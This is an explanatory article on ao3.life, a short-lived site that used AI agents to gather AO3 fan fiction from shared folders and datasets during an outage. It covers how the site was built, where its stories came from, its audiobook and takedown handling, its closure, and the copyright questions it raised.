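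This habit explains how the folders could contain stories that their authors had removed from AO3. Readers of the Draco and Hermione stories that disappeared in early 2024, for instance, had good reason to save copies first. If readers keep the stories they fear will disappear, their collections probably contain more deleted work than a random sample of old AO3 pages would.

Locked stories could end up in shared folders just as easily, because the lock does not apply to downloaded files. Once a reader had uploaded a file to a folder open to anyone with the link, people without an AO3 account could read it.

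Older files could also undo other choices authors had made. A copy saved before an author orphaned a story still carried the author's name. A file saved three years earlier had the text as it was then, including any passage the author had since cut.

Writers could do very little about any of this while AO3 was offline. They couldn't log in to lock or delete a story, or post a notice on their profile. Readers who wanted to ask for permission often couldn't, since many writers can be reached only through comments on AO3. Most people who uploaded files probably wouldn't have asked anyway. Some authors were outraged to find their work on Google Drive, and the argument over whether readers should have shared it continued after the shutdown.

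#### Raw material for copy sites

A shared folder is also much easier to copy than AO3, because AO3's limits on bulk copying don't protect files on Google Drive. A program with a list of folder links can download the files in each folder and use their tags to sort the stories into a searchable library. By the second day of the shutdown, people were putting up websites as substitutes for AO3, and ao3.life was one of those that took stories from the folders.

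In its statements on the security incident, the OTW addressed whether anyone had deleted works or stolen the user database, but not whether an intruder could have copied locked stories or drafts. The stories on the copy sites could also have come from other sources. Readers had been downloading stories for years, and the Russian copy of the 2025 dataset had stayed online. A writer who found a locked story on a copy site in November therefore couldn't conclude that it had leaked through the incident.

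On 1 November the OTW posted safety advice on Tumblr. According to Carpenter, the OTW warned readers not to download files from just anyone and to beware of scams offering "private access to AO3". It also said that no website claiming to be an AO3 mirror (a working duplicate of the archive) was genuine. The site ao3.life appeared the same day.

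## How ao3.life was built in about 40 hours

Almost all the technical detail about ao3.life comes from its maker, Ganesh. After closing the site, Ganesh posted an apology at its address, answered Reddit users' questions below it and added a five-step technical description. The apology is signed "a 17 year old from India", but nobody has confirmed the age or the country. Some Reddit users suspected that a company or a crime syndicate was behind the site. Ganesh denied both, but admitted to one doubter that there was "no way for me to prove it to you".

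Ganesh had reasons to present events favourably. Many writers were angry, some had raised legal action, and it helped to describe the stories as already public and the site as a rushed project by one well-meaning reader. But the account also includes details that Ganesh might have preferred to omit, such as the site having published drafts without Ganesh realising. The technical description is coherent, since each component solves a problem that such a site would have, and it matches what outsiders saw. Cole quoted a homepage that invited visitors to search "every fandom, ship and trope", read on the page, keep the EPUB or listen. However, no outsider has examined the servers, so Ganesh's account is the only evidence for the number of machines and the use of AI agents.

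Writers can check part of this account themselves, because Ganesh published a list of the more than 70,000 links from which the site had taken its material. A writer who finds their own Google Doc on the list knows how it reached ao3.life. But writers can't tell from the list whether Ganesh left any links out.

The figure of 40 hours comes from one of the replies, in which Ganesh counted from the registration of the site's address. Ganesh wrote the reply after the site had closed, so the 40 hours include the time it was open. If it was open for about 24 hours, the first working version took roughly 16. Counting back 40 hours from Monday evening in New York puts the start of the work early on Sunday 1 November, three days after AO3 went offline. Registration dates are normally public, so an outsider could test this claim too.

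When asked why they had done it, Ganesh mentioned a strong desire to read, seeing readers pass folders around, and a "nerdsnipe", programmers' slang for a puzzle too interesting to leave alone. Ganesh thought a pleasant interface and a search bar would improve on Google Drive and the Wayback Machine.

### From scattered files to one library

The first job was to find the stories. According to Ganesh, a "swarm" of AI agents controlled 40 virtual machines and searched the internet for shared drives, earlier scrapes and any other source. Virtual machines are computers simulated in software, and cloud companies rent them out by the hour, so one person can rent 40 for a weekend. Ganesh did not say how many agents there were.

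The agents found links to shared folders on X. Ganesh said they had also found datasets on Hugging Face and Kaggle, another website where people share data, but qualified this with "I believe". That suggests the maker had not closely followed what the agents were bringing in.

Fans had already done some of the searching. An agent that found a guide such as *WHAT TO DO WHILE AO3 IS DOWN*, which linked to a list of folders, would not have needed to search for each one separately.

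#### Turning everything into EPUBs

The material came as PDFs, EPUBs, Google Docs and datasets, which are typically huge tables with one story per row. Ganesh's system converted them to EPUB "where possible".

An EPUB is a compressed package of small web pages, with a file that lists the title, the author and the order of the pages. Text from a dataset is easy to convert to EPUB, because a program only has to wrap each story in a page and add the title. PDFs are harder to convert because they record where each letter sits on the page, often without marking where a paragraph begins. A converter may run paragraphs together or leave a page number in the middle of a sentence. Ganesh did not say how many conversions failed.

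Because of this effort, the site later needed only one reading page and one kind of download, and the text for its audiobooks all came from a single format.

#### Packing the files together

The EPUBs then went into S3 storage. S3 is Amazon's service for storing large numbers of files, but other companies sell storage that works the same way, and Ganesh did not name the provider. Each upload is a separate request, and Ganesh hit the provider's limit on how many requests a customer can make in a given time.

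The way round it was to pack 200 to 300 EPUBs into one archive (here meaning a single large file that contains many smaller ones) and upload that. The saving is easy to work out. Fanlore's reported figure for the site's library is 15,831,236 works. Uploading them one by one within 40 hours would take about 110 uploads every second, day and night. With 250 stories in each archive, the sum is:

15,831,236 ÷ 250 ≈ 63,325 uploads

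That is one upload every 2.3 seconds. With 200 stories per archive, there would be about 79,000 uploads, and with 300, about 53,000. Larger archives reduce the number of requests but not the amount of data.

Packing creates a problem because a reader wants one story, not 250. Ganesh handled this with HTTP Range requests. HTTP is the set of rules browsers and web servers use to exchange files. A browser normally requests a whole file, but a Range request specifies which bytes of the file to send. One byte holds about one letter of plain English text. Online video players can use the same feature when somebody skips to the middle of a film.

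To make such a request, the site needs two numbers for each story. The offset is the position in the archive where the story starts, and the length is how many bytes it takes up. Suppose that the first three stories in an archive have lengths of 120,000, 80,000 and 300,000 bytes:

| Story | Offset | Length | Bytes to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 120,000 | 0 to 119,999 |
| Second | 120,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 to 199,999 |
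| Third | 200,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 to 499,999 |

Counting starts at zero, so the last byte is at the offset plus the length, minus one. Someone who opens the second story downloads 80,000 bytes. If the 250 stories averaged 100,000 bytes each, that would be about 0.3% of the 25 million bytes in the whole archive.

The slice is a complete EPUB, so the browser can open it without the rest of the archive. This works as long as the archive stores the EPUBs end to end. Compressing the whole archive again as one block would have made single stories harder to extract and saved little space, since EPUBs are already compressed. Ganesh compared the method to sprite sheets, the large images in which game developers store many small pictures and show only the part they need. One drawback is that deleting a story from a packed file is more awkward than deleting a separate file.

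#### Search

Readers also needed a way to find a story among millions, so Ganesh used Meilisearch, a search engine that website owners can run on their own servers. A program took the title, tags, summary and similar details from each EPUB and loaded them into Meilisearch.

A search engine of this kind builds an index like the one at the back of a book, with a list of the entries in which each word occurs. When a reader types "Draco" and "bakery", the program compares the two lists and returns the stories that are on both, without opening any of the 63,000 archives. Once the reader picks a story, the site looks up which archive holds it, along with the offset and length. Those numbers were probably stored with the index entry, though Ganesh did not say.

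AO3's download files all set out their tags and summary in the same way, so a short script can read millions of them. A Google Doc has no standard tags or summary, so a draft might have reached the index with little more than a file name.

Some writers wondered how the site had details such as their kudos. Ganesh answered that this information had come with the drives, documents and dataset and was "floating around the internet already". If so, the numbers were as old as the copies. Because a kudos count rarely goes down, it can roughly indicate when a copy was made, but writers could not compare it with the current figure while AO3 was offline.

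#### Keeping the site up

The pages visitors saw ran on SvelteKit, a toolkit for building websites, and Ganesh used a program called Komodo to install new versions. The site had two copies, an arrangement developers call "blue-green", and another program, nginx, sent each visitor's request to whichever copy was in use. While visitors read on the blue copy, a developer can update and test the green one, then switch nginx to it. Ganesh could therefore keep changing the site while thousands of people were using it.

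On ao3.life, nginx also switched copies whenever one failed. According to Ganesh, this is why visitors saw a message that the site was updating when traffic shot up. A second copy protects well against a faulty update but helps less with heavy traffic, because nginx sends everyone who overloaded the blue copy to the green one.

### Where the stories came from

Before the site closed, Kotaku had published a different explanation of the source. In *A Scam Website Is Trying To Cash In On AO3 Outage*, Parrish (2026) wrote on Monday afternoon that ao3.life "appears to have scraped a cached version of AO3". The evidence was that users had found older versions of their stories there, along with works they had deleted or made private.

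A cached version of a website is a saved copy of its pages, such as those in the Wayback Machine. The guess was reasonable because AO3 was offline, so the stories had to come from some copy, and writers were plainly looking at old copies. But it is doubtful that anyone had a complete cache to take. *Archive of Our Own*, a wiki page by Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves websites at risk of disappearing, lists AO3 as "not saved yet". One of the group's contributors had looked for a deleted story some years earlier and found no mirror of AO3, and the Internet Archive's fan fiction collections did not contain it.

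The Wayback Machine also has a gap in its coverage of AO3's adult stories. AO3 makes visitors confirm that they want to see an adult story before showing it, and stores the answer in a cookie, a small file in the browser. According to Archive Team, the Wayback Machine's crawler has no such cookie and cannot save those stories. Adding a few characters to the web address bypasses the question, but somebody has to do this deliberately, so a library made from the Wayback Machine alone would probably be short of explicit stories.

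According to Ganesh, the material came from public drives, Google Docs, an old dataset, and whatever the agents found on Hugging Face and Kaggle. The table shows which kinds of source could have supplied the works that writers found on the site.

| What a writer found | Bulk copy of AO3's public pages | Readers' saved downloads | Open Google Docs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old version of a story | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the document was never updated |
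| A story deleted from AO3 | Yes, if copied before deletion | Yes, if saved before deletion | Yes, if the document still existed |
| A story locked after it was posted | Yes, if copied before locking | Yes | Yes |
| A story locked from the start | No | Yes, if a logged-in reader saved it | Yes |
| A draft never posted or sent to readers | No | No | Yes |

The old and deleted works are consistent with either account. If "cached version" can mean any saved copy of AO3's public pages, a bulk dataset counts as one, and Parrish was right about part of the library. But a cache cannot explain the drafts, because only the author can see a draft on AO3, so a copy of the public pages would not include any.

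Open Google Docs are a more likely source. Many fan writers draft there and send the link to a friend for comments. The links are too long to guess, so the agents must have found them somewhere, perhaps in a public post. A writer might also have put a draft in a folder and later shared the whole folder, forgetting the draft was in it. Ganesh gave the same explanation and, after publishing the source list, added that many of the links included drafts.

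Locked stories are harder to explain. Fanlore records that many writers locked their work in response to the 2025 scrape, but by then it was too late to keep it out of that dataset. Only a story that had been locked since the day it was posted needs another explanation, such as a download by a logged-in reader.

#### The suspicion of a break-in

Ao3.life appeared days after a security incident, so it was natural to ask whether its stories had come from AO3's own servers. Ganesh denied any connection with AO3, the OTW or anyone who had breached the archive. The denial is weak evidence by itself, but the old versions of stories on the site support it. A thief who copied AO3's database in late October would have had the current text of each story, but would have been missing most works deleted years earlier unless they had also reached old backups. The site's mixture of outdated chapters, deleted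 stories and stray documents looks much more like a collection of old files from other people.

This evidence covers the library as a whole, so it can't rule out a different origin for a particular story. The most revealing find would have been a draft that its author had typed directly into AO3 and saved nowhere else, because none of the sources on Ganesh's list could have contained it.

#### Which dataset?

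Ganesh wrote that nearly all the older stories came from an "arcane dataset from years ago", but did not name it. The obvious candidate is the 2025 dataset by nyuuzyou, which reached back to AO3's earliest stories. But it was only about a year and a half old in November 2026, which doesn't fit "years ago" well, and the agents would have needed a copy that survived the takedown. Ganesh may have meant one of the older fan fiction collections on the Internet Archive that Archive Team mentions, several of which the agents could have found.

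The metadata collection by trentmkelly could not have supplied any stories, because nobody could fetch the text from AO3 while the site was offline. The collection's titles and tags could still have helped fill gaps in a search index.

Ganesh described all the material as coming from "public scrapes". It was public in the sense that the agents apparently did not need a password, but the writers had not necessarily made all of it public. Someone who sends a friend a link to half a chapter has not published it, and a reader who uploads a locked story has overridden the author's choice. The agents would not have distinguished these files from stories whose authors were happy for anyone to read them, unless somebody had told them to.

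### How many stories the site had

The figure of 15,831,236 stories reached the press through *What sites are scraping AO3 stories?* (Bartolome, 2026), which attributed it to Fanlore and dated it to 2 November. Nobody could have counted that many stories by hand in a day, so such an exact number most likely came from a counter on the site or from its search engine. That would make it the site's own total rather than an independent check.

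If every entry was a different AO3 work, ao3.life held the equivalent of 84% of the archive, based on the 18,820,000 works listed on the OTW's front page in late October. That would be remarkable for a project started a day or two earlier, and the known sources don't easily account for that many works.

The 2025 dataset had about 12.6 million stories, which leaves 3.2 million to account for. AO3 grew by roughly 3.8 million works between that scrape and the shutdown. New stories alone could have filled the gap only if readers' folders contained more than four-fifths of everything posted after the scrape, including stories that almost nobody had read. But readers save their favourites, so their folders would have been full of popular works, many of them already in the dataset and many repeated from folder to folder.

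Stories that were locked in April 2025 could make up some of the difference, and so could works that authors had deleted before then. There may also be a newer bulk copy that is not publicly known. Some entries may have come from other fan fiction sites, since Ganesh's agents were looking for any source they could find. The simplest explanation is that the total included duplicates. One story could have arrived as a row in a dataset, an EPUB in one folder and a PDF in another. Ganesh wrote that the system arranged files by ID, which would help catch duplicates if the IDs were AO3's own work numbers, but did not say that they were. If the agents also loaded metadata, some entries may have had no story text.

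So 15.8 million is best read as the number of entries the site reported. The number of distinct stories a visitor could open was probably lower, though still well over ten million if the library included a dataset like the 2025 one.

The list of more than 70,000 sources counts links, not entries. One link might lead to a single unfinished chapter, a folder with thousands of EPUBs or a dataset with millions of stories. If one dataset supplied 12.6 million entries, the remaining 3.2 million average about 46 per link, a believable size for a reader's folder. Individual links can differ greatly from that average, since a Google Doc usually holds one story.

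### What the AI agents did

Ganesh used agents to find and collect the material. Later, some of them also helped deal with takedown requests, mainly those that a simple text-matching program could not sort out. It is less clear who wrote the software. Cole called the site vibe-coded, and Minkel used the same term for the copy sites of that week. Ganesh did not use the term, and wrote "I did it all by myself", which could mean writing the code by hand or having no human partners. A working site of this size after about 16 hours suggests a good deal of help from a coding model.

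Ganesh could have done much of the work without agents. Storage services, Range requests, search engines and paired servers are ordinary web development tools that don't depend on AI. An experienced developer could have put them together, though it would have taken days rather than hours. Using a dataset is easier still, because somebody else has already collected and organized the stories, and one person can download it and run a conversion script.

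Even copying AO3 directly didn't require agents, since nyuuzyou did it with just a script that went through the work numbers in order. So most of the stories on ao3.life probably came from material that an ordinary program could have handled.

Agents would have made the most difference with the folders and documents, which have no common numbering. People had posted the links in conversations, guides and lists, and the files came in different formats with different names. One person opening 70,000 links by hand, at half a minute each, would need about 580 hours. A script can open them much faster, but someone must first find the links and then adjust the script for each kind of page. Agents can do both, and 40 machines can work in parallel. Each machine would then have 1,750 links to open, or about one every 80 seconds over 40 hours.

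So the agents probably added a fairly small part of the library, but it was the newest and most sensitive part. An old dataset could not contain a chapter finished in October or a draft on Google Docs. Ganesh did not realise that the files included drafts until after the site was public. Someone opening the folders by hand would have seen unfinished chapters quite soon and could have decided to leave them out. Agents had to be told beforehand not to collect them, and nothing in Ganesh's account indicates that they were.

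Ganesh did not name the language model that ran the agents, the company behind it or the voice model for the audiobooks. He said the website cost under $200 to run, but this does little to identify the model, and the figure may or may not include the cost of the agents. The agents could have run on a commercial service or on a freely downloadable model, and in the second case no AI company could have noticed or stopped the job. It is also unknown whether the model ever objected to collecting other people's stories or warned Ganesh about the drafts.

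## The audiobooks, the takedown requests and the site's closure

The homepage of ao3.life presented the site as a rescue of AO3. In a screenshot quoted by Wright, it read "Relax. It's all here" and mentioned saving the archive "before it can slip away". Cole quoted slightly different wording, so Ganesh probably edited the page while the site was up. The copy was incomplete, since even the site's own total was about three million short of AO3's. AO3 was also not in danger of disappearing, and the OTW had already said that its stories were safe.

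### The offer to readers and writers

Visitors could read the stories on the page or download them as EPUBs, both for free. They could also have a synthetic voice read a story aloud, but they had to pay after the first three minutes.

On a page titled "Authors get paid here", the site promised writers 91% and said it would keep 9% to cover "narration and processing". Cole describes the split as a share of profits and Wright as a share of revenue. The difference matters because a site that had sold 11 audiobooks was unlikely to have any profits. The stated purpose of the 9% suggests that Ganesh meant a share of the sale price, with the site paying its costs from its 9%.

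The 91% share that ao3.life offered authors was generous on paper. ElevenReader Publishing, which lets authors sell audiobooks, pays them 60% of what remains from a direct sale after store fees, according to ElevenLabs' *How are payouts calculated?*. On a $10 web sale, where card processing takes about 3%, an author would get $5.82, compared with the $9.10 ao3.life promised. But ElevenReader's authors have a publishing agreement with the company, while ao3.life had no agreement with anyone.

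The site told writers that they didn't need an account to earn money and that it would "hold your share indefinitely until you collect it". A writer could therefore have had money waiting for a recording they hadn't allowed, on a site they didn't know about. To find out how many copies had sold, they would have had to ask Ganesh. Ganesh later wrote that the plan had been to keep the money until authors got in touch, and called the plan "not very thought out". The apology does not mention refunds for buyers or payments to writers.

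The offer also wasn't what many writers wanted. Fan writers often refuse money for their stories because they believe selling any fan fiction puts the rest at risk. Taking a share would have made them part of the sale they objected to. Word Stream had already tried promising tips in 2024 and failed to win writers over.

### What the narration cost

Neither Ganesh nor the press coverage gives the price of an audiobook, which may have depended on the length of the story.

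At 150 words a minute, a 100,000-word story takes a little over 11 hours to read aloud. The free three minutes cover 450 words. One guide to the cost is the price charged by LyricWinter, a text-to-speech service aimed at fan fiction readers. On 1 October 2026 it charged $6 a month for about three chapters of 5,000 words each, according to LyricWinter's *How to Listen to Fanfiction*. That comes to about 40 cents per 1,000 words.

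| Length of story | Running time | Share that was free on ao3.life | Narration at LyricWinter's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 7 minutes | 45% | $0.40 |
| 5,000 words | 33 minutes | 9% | $2 |
| 15,000 words | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3% | $6 |
| 100,000 words | 11 hours 7 minutes | 0.45% | $40 |

The sample was long enough to judge the voice, but a listener who wanted a novel-length story had to pay for almost all of it.

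The $40 is probably well above what Ganesh paid, because it is a retail price and LyricWinter gives each character a different voice. Someone who runs a freely available voice model on a rented machine pays only for the computing time. Ganesh put the total cost of running the website at under $200. At LyricWinter's rate, one three-minute sample would cost 18 cents, so about 1,100 samples would use up the $200, which is fewer than one for every hundred users. Either the voice was much cheaper than LyricWinter's, or very few users played the samples, or Ganesh left narration out of the figure.

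The site must also have made most of its audio on request. Narrating 1,000 words of each of its 15.8 million entries in advance would have cost more than $6 million at the retail rate, and $63,000 even at a hundredth of that rate.

Hiring a human narrator costs far more, though fans who record podfics narrate for free. Self-Publishing Advice, a website for independent authors, uses a rate of $200 per finished hour in a worked example. At that rate, narrating the 100,000-word story would cost about $2,200.

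### Eleven sales and the server bill

Ganesh reported 126,592 unique users in the first 24 hours and "like 11" audiobooks sold, or about one sale for every 11,500 users. The user count may include some people twice, if they used both a phone and a laptop, and it includes writers looking for their own stories and people curious about the dispute. If only one user in ten wanted something to read, the rate would still be about one sale for every 1,150 of those users.

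One likely reason is that the site gave the text away, and phones and browsers can read text aloud for free, as LyricWinter tells its own potential customers. Buyers also had to trust a day-old website with a payment while people on social media were calling it a scam.

In the apology, Ganesh called the recordings "AI Slop audiobooks" ("slop" is a derogatory term for low-quality AI output) and said they were meant to keep the site running. "I doubt anyone knows how expensive it is to run a server like this," Ganesh wrote, adding that visitors had used terabytes of bandwidth. When a Reddit user later brought up money, Ganesh replied that it "wasn't an insane amount" and put it at under $200, which is less than a sixth of a cent per user.

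The two statements can both be true. A teenager may find $200 a lot, and at $200 a day the site would have cost about $3,400 over the 17 days of the shutdown. The plea makes more sense if it was about future bills rather than money already spent.

The audiobooks were a poor way to pay for a server. Audible, Amazon's audiobook store, sells Ayala's *AI Writing Made Simple*, which has a computer-generated narrator, for $5.99. At that price, 11 sales on ao3.life would have brought in about $66, and the site's 9% share would have been $5.93. To cover $200 from its share, the site would have needed about 370 sales at $5.99, or 11 sales at $202. Each new title sold also meant more narration to pay for. If Ganesh had only wanted to keep the stories readable, leaving out the audio would have been cheaper.

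### Why writers were afraid to make a claim

Writers who wanted the money or wanted a story removed had to contact the site. Parrish reported that ao3.life told them to email from the account tied to their AO3 profile. Cole found a second instruction, to "leave a note on your AO3 profile" as proof of authorship, which nobody could do while AO3 was offline.

Ganesh needed some kind of check, because without one a stranger could have claimed a popular writer's earnings or had a rival's stories removed. A note on a profile is normally a sensible test, since only the account's owner can post it. The email requirement is harder to explain. AO3 knows which address belongs to which account, but if Ganesh really had no connection with AO3, there was nothing to compare the address with unless the writer had made it public, so an honest site would have gained very little from asking for it.

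A dishonest operator could have gained more from the takedown requests, through phishing or doxxing. Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or other sensitive information, usually by posing as somebody they trust. Doxxing means exposing who is behind an online name. An email from the address a writer used for AO3 would link the pen name to that address, and perhaps to a real name.

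The address is also useful to someone trying to get into the account. AO3 (2026) announced in January that logged-out users can request a new password only by giving their email address. A thief who knew the address would still need to get into the mailbox, but could send a convincing fake notice from AO3 while writers were waiting for news from the archive and the OTW had just told them to change reused passwords. The thief could also look for the address in the data from the Fanlore breach and try to work out the password that went with it.

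The OTW has described scammers who sell stolen AO3 accounts to people who think the sale is legitimate. Some buyers then delete the stories in the account, believing it is theirs. The OTW can return the account to its owner, but it can't restore the stories.

#### Was it phishing?

Parrish, citing many social media users, called the site "an elaborate phishing/doxxing attempt" and begged readers not to send the email. The moderators of Reddit's AO3 forum gave their members the same warning.

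The evidence for this was circumstantial but considerable. An anonymous person had put AO3's name on an unauthorised site three days after a security incident and was offering money to writers who wrote in from one specific address. A scammer had posed as AO3's status account during the 2023 outage, and the OTW had warned about new scams on the day ao3.life appeared.

Ganesh rejected the accusation, asking one critic, "do you guys know what phishing is?" Ganesh told another that the site hadn't asked for any personal data and that emails are a normal part of a takedown process. The claim about emails is largely right. The template that the OTW gave fans during the Ebooks Tree dispute also asks for an email address, along with links to the unauthorised copy and an authorised one. But the template accepts a pseudonym and doesn't specify which address to use, so a writer can open a new one for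 the purpose. Contrary to Ganesh's first claim, an email address linked to a pen name is personal data.

Other evidence favours Ganesh. None of the reports describes the site asking for an AO3 password, or a writer losing an account or having their name exposed after contacting it. The site really did hold millions of stories, which a phisher would hardly need, since a convincing homepage and a form would be enough. Ganesh also closed the site within about a day, while many messages were still arriving, which would be odd if the aim was to collect them.

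Carelessness is therefore the likelier explanation. The warnings were still sound, because on Monday afternoon nobody outside the site could tell whether carelessness was the cause. Either way, Ganesh ended up with a mailbox full of messages from fan writers, many presumably sent from the addresses the site had asked for. The apology does not say what will happen to those messages and gives the same mailbox as a contact address.

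### Two thousand requests in a day

Writers had to either send an email that might be a trap or leave their stories on sale, and many sent the email. Ganesh wrote of having "facilitated over 2,000 takedown requests", which could mean that the site had received them or dealt with them. Only Ganesh could count them, though Minkel also writes of thousands across all the copy sites. Over 24 hours, 2,000 requests would average one every 43 seconds. The committee that enforces AO3's rules would take about two weeks to receive that many tickets at its April 2026 rate.

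Ganesh automated the work. A program first searched each message for usernames, links and work numbers using regular expressions, which are patterns that describe what a piece of text looks like. AO3's links to stories, for example, contain the word "works" followed by a number. The program can use a pattern to find that number, without having to interpret the rest of the message, and then look up the story.

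This fails when a writer describes a story instead of linking to it. "Please remove the one where Draco runs a bakery" contains no number. A username that is also an ordinary word could also match unrelated stories. Ganesh passed unclear messages like these to some of the AI agents that had collected the stories. A language model can read the description, search the library and identify the story.

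Takedown requests were probably hardest for writers whose drafts were on the site. A draft from Google Docs has no AO3 number and may not carry the writer's username, so the writer might have had to describe the unpublished story to the site's operator. Removing one entry for a story might also have left a duplicate if the story had reached the library from both a dataset and a reader's folder.

Using agents also created a privacy risk. If the agents ran on a commercial AI service, that company also received the text of the unclear emails, including anything writers had said about their identity. Ganesh hasn't named the model, so writers can't check.

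It is also unclear how Ganesh confirmed that a request came from the author, since profile notes were impossible. The site may have accepted the email alone or skipped the check. Skipping it would have been reasonable for removals, because a mistaken removal only deprives readers of one story on a site that had no right to it.

#### Hiding a story and deleting it

Ganesh's storage design made it much easier to hide a story than to delete it. Each EPUB was stored in a large archive file with hundreds of others. To hide a story, Ganesh only had to delete its entry from the search engine and any page that linked to it. Visitors would then be unable to find the story, but the EPUB would still be in the archive file, and anyone who had noted its position there might still have been able to download it.

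Deleting the story properly takes more work, because storage of this kind replaces whole files and does not cut pieces out of them. The steps are:

1. Download the archive that contains the story.
2. Build a new archive without it.
3. Work out the new position of every story that came after it.
4. Upload the new archive in place of the old one.
5. Correct those positions in the site's records.

If an archive's first three stories are 120,000, 80,000 and 300,000 bytes long, the third starts at byte 200,000. If the site deletes the second, the third moves up to byte 120,000. Until the site updates its records, a reader who asks for the third story gets a slice that begins 80,000 bytes too late, and the file won't open. It is simpler to overwrite the second story with 80,000 zeros, which leaves the other stories in place, but the site still has to upload the whole archive again.

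Removing one story this way means downloading and re-uploading about 25 million bytes to delete 100,000, if the archive holds 250 stories of that average size. A computer can do that in seconds. Removing all of a writer's stories is harder, because stories posted over ten years could be in many different archives. If 2,000 writers each wanted 20 stories removed, Ganesh might have had to rebuild tens of thousands of the roughly 63,000 archives while running into the storage provider's upload limit.

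Ganesh wrote that the agents removed "the offending rows" from the search engine, the storage and the site. The storage held files rather than database rows, so his description doesn't establish whether the agents rebuilt the archives. A writer who searched for their story afterwards would have found nothing either way. Neither method would have affected EPUBs that visitors had already downloaded, as the homepage had encouraged them to do.

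### The closure on Monday evening

News of the site spread through screenshots on Tumblr and posts on Reddit, Bluesky and X. One Reddit user quoted by Wright called it a "huge violation of trust" and objected that Ganesh had fed writers' work to an AI as well as selling it. A long thread on the AO3 subreddit became the main place to discuss the site, and a moderator posted the reply there that the OTW was sending to people who reported it. The OTW said it knew about ao3.life and was taking action, but asked for patience because "the legal system is much slower than online life".

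Parrish's article, with that message in it, came out at 4:30 on Monday afternoon in New York. Ganesh took the site down that evening.

The OTW has not said what action it took, and it is unclear whether that action had any effect. Ganesh mentioned a "cease and desist action", a formal demand to stop, but did not say who sent it. Ganesh thought it applied only to individual works but took it as "a sign that I was doing something wrong". No company seems to have forced the closure. If the host or the firm that registered the address had cut the site off, Ganesh could not easily have posted an apology at its address.

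By Ganesh's account, the site closed because so many writers showed that it had upset them. That is believable, although Ganesh also had a growing bill, almost no income and a legal threat to think about. The apology presents the closure as a way to make amends, on the grounds that there was no better way to show regret. Ganesh then replied to users in the subreddit thread one by one, mostly with further apologies. One reply was just "Gone forever", which probably referred to the site. Ganesh did not say whether the stored stories were gone as well.

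At the end of the page, after the technical description, Ganesh wrote that the project had been "really fun" and that the urgency "made me feel really cool". Wright called the apology "hand-wringing" but also saw what looked like heartfelt contrition in it.

#### The site's poll

Before the site closed, Ganesh ran a poll there asking visitors whether it made them happy. Happy received 3,184 votes (49%) and sad received 3,057 (47%). Those percentages imply about 6,500 votes in total, so around 260 must have been for some other answer. If each person voted once, about one user in twenty took part.

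The poll suggests that the site had supporters as well as critics, which fits Ganesh's remark that there was "a lot of love" outside Reddit and Twitter. It can't show how AO3's readers felt in general, or even how the site's own visitors felt, because people chose whether to answer. Readers who had just found a favourite story, and writers who had just found their own, had more reason to vote than someone who glanced at the page and left. People who stayed away because of the moderators' warning never saw the question. It is also unknown whether one person could vote several times.

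Even in a random sample of 6,500 people, a lead of 127 votes would be too small to distinguish from a tie. The poll did not separate readers from writers, so its results don't show whether the happy votes came from one group and the sad votes from the other. Ganesh wrote that the near-even split "made me realize that I wasn't doing the right thing", though a large majority of happy readers would not have meant that the writers had consented.

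## What copyright law offered the writers

Under US law, the copyright owner decides whether a story can be republished, regardless of any poll of readers, and it isn't obvious that a fan writer owns any copyright. Hannah, a hypothetical writer in Ohio, posted a 100,000-word story on AO3 in 2021 in which Draco Malfoy runs a bakery. She used a pen name, never charged anyone and never registered the story with the US Copyright Office. On 2 November 2026 she found it on ao3.life, with an audiobook for sale.

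### Whether Hannah owns her story

Copyright begins as soon as an author writes down something original. It covers Hannah's sentences, her scenes and the bakery assistant she invented. It doesn't cover the idea of a wizard who bakes, because U.S. federal law excludes ideas, and it doesn't give her rights to Draco. In February 2020, when several phone apps were offering fan fiction without permission, the OTW told writers that they automatically own what they add to their source, and that nobody may copy or sell it without their consent.

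That answer leaves out section 103(a), in the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* (2014), which denies protection to any part of a work that uses copyrighted material "unlawfully". Draco is on nearly every page of Hannah's story. If her use of him infringes the Harry Potter copyright, she may have no copyright to enforce against Ganesh or anybody else.

A congressional report from 1976, printed with the section, explains what "unlawfully" means. Someone who translates a novel without permission gets no copyright in the translation. But an author who had no permission can still get copyright if the use was lawful for another reason, such as fair use. Fan writers usually think of fair use as a defence against the studio. Hannah also needs it to have a copyright claim of her own, unlike someone who writes about real people or about a character whose copyright has expired.

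*Anderson v. Stallone* (1989) is the standard authority against a fan writer who claims copyright in her story. Timothy Anderson wrote a 31-page outline for a fourth Rocky film and hoped to sell it to the studio. After *Rocky IV* came out, he sued Sylvester Stallone and others for copying his outline. A federal court in California held that copyright protected the Rocky characters, that Anderson had used them without permission, and that he therefore had no copyright in any of the outline, even the parts he had made up. In 2023 a judge of the same court dismissed a claim by Demetrious Polychron, who had written and sold a sequel to *The Lord of the Rings* and alleged that Amazon's television series copied it. The Tolkien estate then won an injunction against Polychron's book.

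Both men had tried to make money from their stories and were suing people who had rights in the originals. *Keeling v. Hars* (2015) is closer to Hannah's position. Jaime Keeling had written a stage parody of the film *Point Break* without permission. A production company paid her for a short run, then continued to stage it without paying her. The company argued that she had no copyright because her script was unauthorised. A federal appeals court in New York disagreed, holding that her parody was fair use and that she owned what she had added. She kept a jury award of $250,000.

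Hannah's story is not a parody, so she would still have to show that it is fair use, which it is under the OTW's reading of the law.

Betsy Rosenblatt, the OTW legal chair, told Syfy that the legality of fan fiction "isn't very controversial". The argument is that Hannah has told a new story, given it away and taken no sales from J. K. Rowling. Stevenson's *The Poorer the Author the Better Their Art* argues that even fan fiction written for profit can be fair use.

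The Supreme Court made the fair use argument harder in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). It held that adding new meaning to a work is not enough by itself, because copyright owners also have the right to license adaptations, which usually add something new. The justification for borrowing Draco is weaker in a romance that simply uses him than in a parody that makes fun of him. Hannah probably still has the better case, since she sold nothing and it is hard to see what Rowling lost, but the cases above don't settle the question.

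A defence under section 103(a) would also have been awkward for Ganesh. It would have meant arguing that Hannah's story infringes the Harry Potter copyright, when ao3.life had been distributing the story and selling a recording of it. Winning against Hannah that way would have helped Rowling's lawyers in any case against ao3.life.

### Whether ao3.life could copy it

If Hannah owns her story, only she can authorise copies, adaptations or public distribution. Posting on AO3 gave the archive permission to display the story, and the download button at most implies permission for readers to keep a copy. Neither permission lets a stranger sell it as an audiobook. The promised 91% share doesn't change this, because Hannah never accepted the offer.

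Ganesh could still have claimed fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a guide to takedowns, lists the four factors a court considers.

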